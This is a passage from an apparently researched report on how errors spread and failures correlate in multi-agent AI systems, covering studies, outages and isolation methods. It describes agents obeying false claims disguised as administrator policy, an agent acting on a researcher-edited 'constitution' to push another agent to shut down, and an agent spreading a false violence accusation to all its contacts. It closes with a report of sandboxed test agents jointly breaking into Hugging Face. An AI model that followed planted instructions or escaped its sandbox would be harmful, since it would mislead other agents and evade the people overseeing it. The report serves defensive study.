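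In both hub frameworks, an error planted at the hub reached every agent. An error planted at an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. This agrees with the model's prediction that errors are more dangerous when they start at a hub.

In a second set of tests, an attacker inserted one false claim as an ordinary message. The agents worked on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and Xie and colleagues recorded how often the claim ended up in the final result. When the claim was stated plainly, it almost never did, except in MetaGPT's mathematics runs, where it succeeded 47% of the time. When such a claim was presented as company policy or an administrator's instruction, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the figure was 32% to 52%. An invented security emergency worked about as well. CrewAI and LangGraph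 nominally have the same hub layout, so the way agents are connected does not alone explain how far an error spreads.

Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them did little to stop the disguised claims, which still reached the final result in 81% to 99% of runs across the three frameworks tested. Screening each message against already confirmed claims worked much better, but this method intercepts errors between agents instead of getting the agents to correct them.

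Xie and colleagues also fitted *b* and *d* to the recorded spread. With no defence in place, the fitted *d* was between 0 and 0.1, far below the 0.5 in the worked example, which puts any of these networks with two-way links well above the threshold. But the fits are weak evidence for the model. The codeword runs lasted only five rounds, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can easily fit so few points. Agents also had no reason to correct a meaningless codeword.

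The later an error is corrected, the more work is based on it. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a workflow, the agents had produced one round's worth of material based on the error. By the sixth step, they had produced about four rounds' worth. These figures don't measure how hard the material was to repair, but someone has to check all of it.

The paper does not name which language model the agents use, so it is hard to judge how a team built on the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

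### Errors that shrink along a chain

Passing work from agent to agent can also remove errors. In the main experiment of *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked mistakes that models made on their own, rather than planting errors. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten encyclopedic topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and any earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. A program split each answer into individual claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning less support from reference facts and a judging model.

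In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues call the ratio of the last score to the first the amplification factor, which is below 1 when errors shrink along the chain and above 1 when they grow. It was 0.645 in the three-agent chains and 0.837 in the two-agent chains.

As claims passed from one agent to the next, 35% were corrected and 19% became less wrong, while 21% of the mistakes survived unchanged and 7% grew. Another 11% of claims disappeared, and in 4% of cases an agent spoiled a correct claim or removed it needlessly. Factual accuracy fell slightly over three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769. Part of the improvement in the main score therefore came from the agents saying less.

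The order of the models could also explain the fall in score, where lower is better. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3 had the worst score of the three and LLaMA the best, so the score could have fallen along the chain even if no agent had corrected another. A separate test varied the order. When GPT-5.3 answered last, with earlier answers to work from, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with its score of about 0.418 when it answered first. This improvement of 0.08 to 0.09 is a little over half of the fall in the main experiment, so correction along the chain seems to be real but smaller than that fall suggests.

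Errors most likely shrank in these chains but spread in Xie and colleagues' teams because the later agents differed in what they could check. A language model is trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis, so it can recognise a mistake about it. It has no independent knowledge of where a company keeps its data, so it has to accept a notice about this without checking it. Errors about private, recent or local facts, such as the claim that a supplier wants payment in advance, probably spread most easily, and a company's agents mostly exchange facts of this kind.

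### Two weeks with live agents

Both experiments used short tasks with a fixed set of messages. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six agents over two weeks, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

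The clearest case of attempted spread began when a researcher proposed to Ash, one of the Kimi agents, that they write a constitution for the chat server together. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also sent the link to a third agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues do not report that the other agents followed the rules, so the documented spread stops at Ash's messages to them.

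A false accusation spread further when, in a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash that a named person was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes other participants were asking about the message. An agent with many contacts can act as a hub even if the network's designers didn't plan for one.

In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), and began designing a protocol for coordinating agents. This is an example of persistence more than of spread, since a person had started both agents, but it shows how long two agents can keep replying to each other when nothing ends the exchange.

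Other attempts failed. A researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update containing encoded instructions for any agent that read it to send out its identifier and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the text and refused to post it. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not how often they happen, and they did not record every failed attempt. Their agents were also less independent than the descriptions may suggest. People started most actions, and software faults often kept scheduled tasks from running. Newer models have since replaced both models they used.

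### Links that carry errors and corrections

Doug and Mira, the two agents on Claude Opus 4.6, showed how a correction can pass from one agent to another. A researcher had asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. When both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like a step-by-step attempt to probe their systems, and Mira replied that it would stop complying. Mira would have had no warning without the channel.

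The same channel could also reinforce a mistake. Another researcher emailed both agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the claim, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But both had relied on the owner's chat account to check the claim. If an impostor had controlled that account, both agents would have been wrong, and their agreement would have made them more confident.

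Removing links can therefore reduce accuracy. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a network can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to contain errors. To model accuracy, they assumed that each agent answers a yes-or-no question, hears its neighbours' answers and takes the majority view. If each agent is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, it needs 16 neighbours for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

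For contagion, they multiplied three numbers to get the average count of new errors that each error causes, when errors are still rare:

*R* = *qτk*

Here *k* is the number of links per agent, *τ* is the expected number of times an error crosses each link before the agent holding it corrects it, and *q* is the probability that an agent that receives the error adopts it. The error can take hold if *R* is above 1. With *τ* = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, the limit is 25 links per agent, so a network of 32 agents with 16 to 24 links each meets both requirements. With *q* = 2/3, *R* is already 1.28 at 16 links, and no arrangement of links meets both. The designers would have to make the agents more accurate or less likely to adopt errors they receive.

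This result depends on whether a new link weakens the existing ones. If each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, an extra recipient weakens the sender's other links, and *R* stays the same however many links there are. But a new reader of a shared notes file does not reduce how much the others read, so every new reader adds to the spread.

Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks in networks of 32 agents. With *q* = 1/3 and a fixed exposure per link, the share of runs in which the error reached at least seven agents rose from 5% at 16 links per agent to 20% at 30, with no jump when *R* passed 1. In a network of this size, the risk rises gradually around the threshold, so an overseer should not treat an *R* just below 1 as safe.

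In their test with a real model, six instances of grok-4.3 answered 36 invented questions. Each instance had private evidence of a stated reliability, and a false report from a neighbour was labelled 80% reliable. The average number of neighbours that adopted the planted error rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, which was one-third of the exposed neighbours each time. That share resulted from the design, because the model followed the stated reliabilities exactly in all 420 decisions and only two of the six agents had private evidence weaker than 80%. The test confirms that more links expose more agents, but it gives little evidence of how readily a model believes a false message that has no reliability label.

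The accuracy half of the calculation probably overstates the benefit of links. It assumes the agents make mistakes independently, but agents that run on the same model often make the same mistake. Each extra opinion then improves accuracy less, so agents need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, and the range of acceptable networks narrows or disappears.

Choosing where corrections enter may help more than adding or removing links. Yu and colleagues used their model to choose a single agent and gave retrieved evidence only to that agent. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no evidence, and the system processed 16% more text. Giving the evidence to every agent meant processing nearly twice as much text in total. Compared with giving it to one agent, this worked clearly better with one of the three models tested, slightly better with another and slightly worse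 with the third. Good information evidently doesn't have to reach every agent directly to improve the final answer.

### From laboratory tasks to deployed networks

Laboratory experiments can establish causes because the experimenter knows what the error was, where it began and what would have happened without it. They are also useful for comparing layouts. An error at a hub reaches far more agents than one at a worker, a finding that follows from both the model and the tests and does not depend on the exact rates.

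These rates transfer poorly to working companies. The experiments above mostly used two to six agents, for a few rounds, on tasks with known answers. A company's agents may work for months and accumulate notes, and people and ordinary software interrupt the spread of errors at many points. For example, a supplier can dispute a wrong payment, and a database can reject an order with an invalid code. These interruptions raise *d*, while the accumulated notes lower it. None of the five studies measured the balance between these effects in a working company.

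An overseer can roughly measure how an error spreads. Xie and colleagues' codeword method would work in a real network, where the overseer would plant a harmless, unique string in one agent's input and search the logs for it. This shows where text can travel, but an agent may copy a codeword and still reject a false claim, so the overseer also needs to plant harmless false statements that the agents have a reason to check.

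In REPA, Yu and colleagues compared each agent's inputs and outputs with and without an error, then combined the measurements along the workflow to predict the effect on the whole. The method was better at ranking conditions from least to most affected than at predicting the size of the effect. Its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for predictions made directly from the initial error, without looking at the agents in between. The advantage was much smaller for the size of the effect, where the average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct predictions.

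Estimates for each agent became fairly stable after about 100 measurements. The purchasing network has three specifications, so it would need about 300 measurements if the four buying agents still behave alike. A new model or a reworded instruction can change how readily an agent accepts or corrects a claim, and the measurements then have to start again.

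## How shared models and shared compute make components fail together

Adding a second and a third reviewing agent should make the purchasing network much safer, because a faulty order would have to get past all three. If each reviewer misses 10% of faulty orders and the misses are independent, 1 in 1,000 faulty orders gets through, compared with 100 in 1,000 with a single reviewer.

The misses are not independent if the reviewers run on the same model, follow the same instructions or check orders against the same outdated supplier list. Such misses are common-cause failures, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple component failures with shared root causes. Cutting the links between components can stop contagion but doesn't prevent common-cause failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has found that an increased potential for these failures often adds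 substantially to the risk from a deficiency at a plant.

### Why extra reviewers add so little

Reliability engineers' most basic model of the problem uses a single number, *β*, for the fraction of each component's failures that have a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that the common cause, when it occurs, makes every component in the group fail. If each of *n* components fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail together is roughly

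*P* ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ

The second term is the chance that all the components fail separately, which the basic model leaves out because it is usually tiny. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and half of those misses have a common cause. The chance that all three miss a fault is then 0.05 + 0.05³, or about 5%, which is 50 times the chance if they were independent.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, per 1,000 faulty orders: independent | One-tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
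|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 |

When half of the misses are shared, adding a second and third reviewer halves the number of bad orders that get through, and adding more reviewers changes almost nothing. Reducing the shared fraction to a tenth would cut the number from 50 to 11. A company with three reviewers therefore gains more by finding out what they have in common than by adding a fourth.

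### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

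Most later studies report the error correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. It gives an effective number of models,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

which is the number of independent models whose average error rate would be equally reliable as evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to judges, models that choose the better of two answers, much as a reviewing agent does. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data, also used panels of judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities.

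| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

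The strongest models made some of the most correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on the main test, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because every judge that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, and accurate judges have few real errors to dilute the effect. *Shared Item-Level Error* checked its own key and found suspected mistakes in 5.5% of items, but removing those items changed the average errors by only about 5%.

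A whole group of components can fail together even when the average correlation between pairs is low. Suppose three reviewers check orders, each misses 10% of the faulty ones, and each pair misses 5% together. The same 5% might get past all three reviewers, or each pair might miss a different 5%, so that no faulty order gets past all three. If one objection blocks an order, 5% of faulty orders go through in the first case and none in the second. If blocking an order takes a majority vote, 5% go through in the first case and 15% in the second. The correlations are identical in both cases, so a company has to count the faulty orders that get past the voting rule it actually uses.

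Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 difficult mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote or router that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 94.8% of those problems. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and newer models have probably solved some of the problems since.

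Majority voting can give worse results than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting had no way to identify which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

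Some pairs of models are much more likely to err together than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviations from reference answers across 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. Two models can therefore err almost independently, but their names alone are not enough to predict whether they will.

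### Several versions of the same program

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions keeps a fault in one from affecting the result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a missile-interception program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

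Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the written requirements, a common cause that changing the model cannot remove.

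Voting still helped a lot. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, and groups of three failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 224 programming problems, groups of five raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. Redundancy among AI components is therefore worth having, but multiplying their error rates as if failures were independent greatly overestimates its benefit.

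### How other users' requests can change an output

Components that share a model server can affect one another even if they exchange no messages. The server processes requests in batches to use its processors more efficiently. A batch can contain requests from different customers, and its size depends on how busy the server is.

The batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and this can change the result because computers round as they add. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 if it added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because each 4 disappears in rounding. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Real servers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still decide which of two almost equally probable words comes next. The rest of the text may then diverge, because the model generates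 each word from the earlier ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference* notes that this happens even when the software always picks the most probable word.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this mechanism in September 2025. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes the lab's conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all services that run language models can give different outputs for the same prompt. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's account of the research, reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all the outputs matched, but the change added about 34% overhead.

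In the purchasing network, a reviewing agent that is nearly undecided about an order might approve it in a quiet hour and reject it in a busy one, even though no component has changed. Other customers' traffic is therefore another link missing from the network diagram. It is probably a weak cause of joint failures, because rounding differences don't push every component towards the same mistake. It mainly makes behaviour harder to reproduce. To test whether an agent got an error from a suspect message, someone has to rerun the task many times with the message and many times without it. A company that runs its own model can spend more to get identical outputs, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer them.

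### When an overload outlasts its cause

A busy server can also stop answering altogether, and retries from the programs that depend on it can keep it from recovering. Suppose a model server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. Clients resend a request after every ten seconds without an answer, up to three times. If the server stops for 30 seconds, 54,000 requests are waiting by the end, and clients are sending 3,600 a second, of which 900 are new and 2,700 are retries.

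When the server starts working again, it needs 54 seconds to clear the requests already in the queue. A new request therefore waits much longer than ten seconds, and its sender gives up and tries again. Every answer comes too late to use, so 3,600 requests a second keep arriving and the queue grows by 2,600 a second. Engineers call this a metastable failure because the overload sustains itself after the original fault has gone.

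Without retries, the same fault would leave 27,000 requests waiting, and after about three minutes the server would again answer new requests within ten seconds. Retries are harmful here because the server spends its time on requests that nobody is still waiting for. If it discarded those, it could give 1,000 useful answers a second, more than the 900 it needs to give, and the queue would shrink.

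Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If an agent's harness tries each model call up to four times, and the library beneath it makes up to four attempts for each of those, one step of a task can produce 16 requests. Clients can prevent most of this by limiting retries to a small share of their traffic. With a limit of 10%, the 900 requests a second could rise to at most 990, which is within the server's capacity.

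Servers can't easily filter out retries, because they come from genuine customers. According to Microsoft's analysis, quoted in iTnews' *Code defect behind Easter outage for Azure*, clients' retries added to an existing overload during an April 2021 failure in the address service of its Azure cloud. The defences against abnormal surges let the retries through because they counted as legitimate traffic.

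### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how long an overload can continue after staff repair the fault that started it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that maintained internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia. For safety, three copies of one program updated the addresses, each from a separate zone, but this redundancy made the fault possible. On the night of 19 October, one copy fell far behind and wrote an outdated set of addresses over a newer one. At the same moment, another copy was deleting outdated sets, and it deleted the one that had just come into use. This left the database without addresses, and the automated system could not repair the record.

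Staff restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption went on for nearly 12 more hours. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers must regularly renew a lease on each server to be able to start new virtual machines on it. It needed the database to renew these leases, and so many expired during the outage that, when the database came back, renewals timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually emptied the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

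Automatic health checks then caused more trouble. New virtual machines came into service before their network settings reached them, so they failed the checks even though they worked properly. The checking system repeatedly removed healthy capacity and put it back. Connection errors ended only after engineers switched off the automatic removal.

Some customers outside Virginia also had problems. Users of Redshift, another AWS database, could not log in with certain credentials in any region, because a defect made the service send requests to a system in Virginia. The AWS support site switched to another region as designed, but it depended on a service that held account data. The site's designers had prepared for that service to stop responding, but not for the invalid responses it returned, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users.

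### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Three conditions, each harmless on its own, combined to stop Microsoft's email service for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* quotes the explanation by Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible. In July, the company introduced a defect into the gateway servers that pass traffic to its office services. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service switched to this gateway from another, as designed. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason.

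The load then rose until the defect made servers stop responding. Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which made those more likely to fail too. When a gateway loses 14% of its capacity, its other servers each have to carry about 16% more traffic, and when it loses half, they have to carry twice as much. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they mostly used less powerful machines, where it was less severe.

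Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that the usual barriers between parts of the gateway also failed. When servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a correction, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* says that Microsoft also restored service in phases after an outage of its Azure cloud in October 2025, to avoid a new overload.

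The symptoms made the cause hard to find. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports that Microsoft first suspected a surge in demand, then found that many servers had dropped out, overloading the rest. Users were misled too. Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* found that outage reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced back. An agent that sees only its own failed requests would have even less evidence of the cause.

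### Resuming without repeating

Restoring an agent's connection doesn't establish what happened to the work it had started. Suppose the purchasing network sends the €2,280 order for air filters just before an outage. The supplier receives it, but its confirmation never arrives. The agent's saved state is the same as it would be if the order had been lost. If the agent sends the order again, the company may pay €4,560 for 400 filters. Dropping the order would leave the maintenance team with none if the supplier had never received it.

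Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article about the Microsoft outage, calls this first retry perhaps the most dangerous moment. With six of 40 unfinished orders already accepted by suppliers, resending them all would duplicate those six, and cancelling them all would lose the other 34.

A unique identifier solves much of the problem. The buying agent's harness gives the order a number and saves that number before sending the order. If the supplier's system sees the same number twice, it returns the original confirmation instead of creating another order. Engineers call such a request idempotent, because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

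For this to work, the harness has to keep the same number through a restart. A language model that plans the purchase again may word the order differently. If the harness then assigns a new number, the supplier will treat it as a new order. The supplier must also keep old numbers for long enough. A system that deleted them after 24 hours would barely have covered the Microsoft outage, and many customers would have resumed work later than that. El Cronista reports that Microsoft extended its retry period for undelivered emails from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages. Resending a stored email is much safer than repeating a payment that has no identifier.

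Identifiers don't show whether somebody has met the same need in another way. For example, the maintenance manager might phone the other supplier during the outage and buy the filters there. The manufacturer therefore also has to compare its list of unfinished orders with suppliers' order books, bank payments and staff notes. It can then close the orders that went through and resend the missing ones if they are still needed and approved. Someone has to investigate any records that disagree. Eurasia Review suggests that agents could help prepare this comparison but should not make new purchases just because an old task looks unfinished.

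The city council of Hamilton in New Zealand acted with this kind of caution after the Microsoft outage. It kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend, though residents could still pay at the counter, then reopened the services one by one after checks. Reopening in stages also avoids the surge when every waiting program starts again at once. The council's services were not AI agents, so the example shows only that an organisation can wait longer than its provider before it resumes work. Waiting has drawbacks, which would be much more serious for a hospital that needed supplies than for a council with an open counter.

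### What a second model or provider adds

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat, but the size of the reduction varies between studies. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. With three reviewers, that difference would raise the effective number of independent reviewers from 1.5 to 1.8. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference for leading models, with correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between providers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from another family did not reduce shared errors either.

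The errors of strong and weak models overlap much less, partly because weak models make more errors. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number to 3.8, but the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second, harder test, the combined panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

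Changing the form of the work can also reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate program requirements into formal statements. On one test, two wrong translations had the same meaning in 10.1% of cases when they used the same formal language and 5.7% when they used different ones. On another test, the figure fell only from 25% to 22%. A check that uses no language model, such as a fixed spending limit or a comparison with the supplier's own records, probably differs more from the reviewing agent than another model would. The manufacturer could test any proposed reviewer on a few hundred past orders with known faults and count how many it catches that the current reviewer misses.

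A second provider is more clearly useful against outages. If each of two providers is unavailable 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down at once for about nine and a half hours a year, which is still far less than 88. Rediff reports that in the Microsoft outage, Teams and the file services recovered earlier than the email service because they could move to another gateway and it could not.

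The same outage also shows what can go wrong with a backup, because moving Teams traffic had helped trigger it. A backup needs enough spare capacity for the extra load, and other customers may want that capacity at the same time. ITPro puts AWS's share of the cloud market at about 30% and Azure's at 20%. If those shares roughly reflect how much work each provider handles, moving all of AWS's customers to Azure would multiply Azure's load by two and a half. A provider that could easily handle one company's requests might therefore fail if all the customers switched to it at once.

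A second model also needs its own prompts, tests and monitoring. The survey Marshall reported found that replacing a model usually takes weeks of extra engineering, and keeping two models ready means repeating part of that work whenever either changes. The purchasing network can usually wait a day for air filters, so a person who phones suppliers during an outage may be a cheaper backup.

Two providers can also depend on the same third service. During the Microsoft outage, the connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read customers' Microsoft email both returned errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A company that had bought both models in case one failed would have been unable to reach its mail through either, even though the models themselves still worked. Login services can create the same problem. If one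 identity service controls an agent, its override and the backup application, all three can become unavailable together, according to Eurasia Review. A company can find such dependencies by blocking one service at a time in a test and checking whether its staff can still stop the agents and place an order.

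## Failure isolation

A company that cannot prevent every fault can still limit how far each one spreads. Engineers measure this by the fault's blast radius, meaning the components and outside parties it can reach. In the Microsoft outage, the blast radius of one gateway defect included the email connectors for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although the two models have no link to each other.

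### Finding the blast radius

The blast radius of a fault is everything the fault can affect, directly or indirectly. An engineer can find it by drawing an arrow from one item to another wherever a fault in the first can affect the second, then following the arrows from where the fault starts. The drawing has to include shared services and outside companies as well as components.

It depends on the kind of fault, because a link that carries one kind may not carry another. Three faults in the second buying agent of the purchasing network have very different reach:

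| Fault | How it travels | Other components within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong quantity in one order | The drawn link to the reviewing agent | 1 of 5 |
| A false note about a supplier | The notes file, then the orders based on it | 4 of 5 |
| A loop that repeats model calls without end | The company's allowance with its model provider | 5 of 5 |

Only the wrong quantity spreads solely along the paths in the designers' diagram. The counts in the table are worst cases. A blast radius shows where a fault can spread, but not how likely it is to spread there or how much harm it does. For example, a wrong quantity may cost the company more than having all six components idle for an hour.

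### Barriers and the faults they stop

A sandbox is an environment for running a component's code with restricted access to the network and the host computer. If a buying agent opens a supplier's spreadsheet that contains malicious code, the sandbox keeps that code from reaching the company's other files. It does not stop a false price in the same spreadsheet from spreading, because the agent's job is to pass prices on.

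Narrow permissions limit the harm a component can do with its legitimate access. Under the security principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task requires. The buying agents can draft orders but cannot pay for them, so a misled agent still needs the reviewing agent's approval. This protection weakens if several components share one credential. Each then has all the access that any of them needs, and the logs may not show which one used it.

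A company can contain overloads and crashes by dividing its service into cells, which are complete copies with their own servers and storage, each handling a fixed share of the work. A crash or a corrupted database in one cell leaves the others running. Cells do not help against a defect they all share, such as a faulty model version that the company installs in every cell on the same day.

A circuit breaker is a program that cuts a link when it detects too many failures. For example, it might stop all calls to a server after five failures in a row, wait a minute and let one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, normal traffic resumes. In the earlier example of an overloaded model server, retries kept 3,600 requests a second coming in. If those requests came from 1,000 client programs that each had such a breaker, the load would drop to about 17 trial calls a second, and the server could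 clear its 54,000 waiting requests in under a minute.

Breakers can also stop content errors. For example, the purchasing network could suspend any buying agent that has three of its last ten orders rejected. But a breaker needs a measurable symptom, and there is none if the reviewing agent approves an order with bad payment terms. Breakers can also cut working links, just as the health checks removed healthy machines during the AWS outage.

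Quotas limit how much of a shared resource one component can use. If the company's allowance is 100,000 tokens a minute, capping each of the four buying agents at 15,000 leaves at least 40,000 for the router and the reviewing agent, even if all four buying agents get stuck in loops. Quotas do not prevent an agent from writing false notes.

### Eight servers, shared in pairs

Suppose a provider serves 2,800 customers from eight servers, and one customer's requests crash every server that handles them. If all customers use all eight servers, this customer can disable the service for everyone. If the provider divides the servers into four fixed pairs with 700 customers each, the requests crash only one pair, and a quarter of the customers lose service.

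The provider can limit the damage further without buying another server by using a method called shuffle sharding. Eight servers give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs, so the provider can assign 100 customers to each pair. The faulty customer still disables two servers, but only the 100 customers assigned to that pair lose all service.

| Effect of losing two servers | Customers, four fixed pairs | Customers, 28 overlapping pairs |
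|---|---|---|
| Both of the customer's servers fail | 700 | 100 |
| One fails | 0 | 1,200 |
| Neither fails | 2,100 | 1,500 |

The 1,200 customers in the middle row keep their service only if their software switches to the server that still works. The six remaining servers then each carry about 29% more load than usual. If they lack the capacity for it, they could fail in turn, as Microsoft's gateway servers did.

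Giving each customer a larger group of servers reduces the number of customers who lose all their servers, but more customers lose some of them. If each customer gets four of the eight servers, there are 70 possible combinations, and a customer that disables its four takes only 40 customers completely offline. However, only 40 others keep all their servers, and the four working servers have to carry nearly twice their usual load.

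One service common to every cell can undo most of this. Suppose all eight servers check logins with the same identity service, and a fraction *q* of these faults crash it too. With *c* equally used combinations, the expected share of customers who lose all service is

*q* + (1 − *q*)/*c*

With 28 pairs and *q* = 0.1, the expected loss is 13.2%, compared with 3.6% if the identity service never fails. The identity service therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the expected loss. Even with a thousand servers and many more combinations, the expected loss would stay above 10%, so the provider would gain more from dividing or protecting the identity service than from adding servers.

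Unrelated organisations can depend on the same service through a shared supplier. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* describes how one cybersecurity firm's faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world. Having separate computers did not isolate these organisations from the fault because they all received the same update.

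### Separate sandboxes with one package service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes jointly broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

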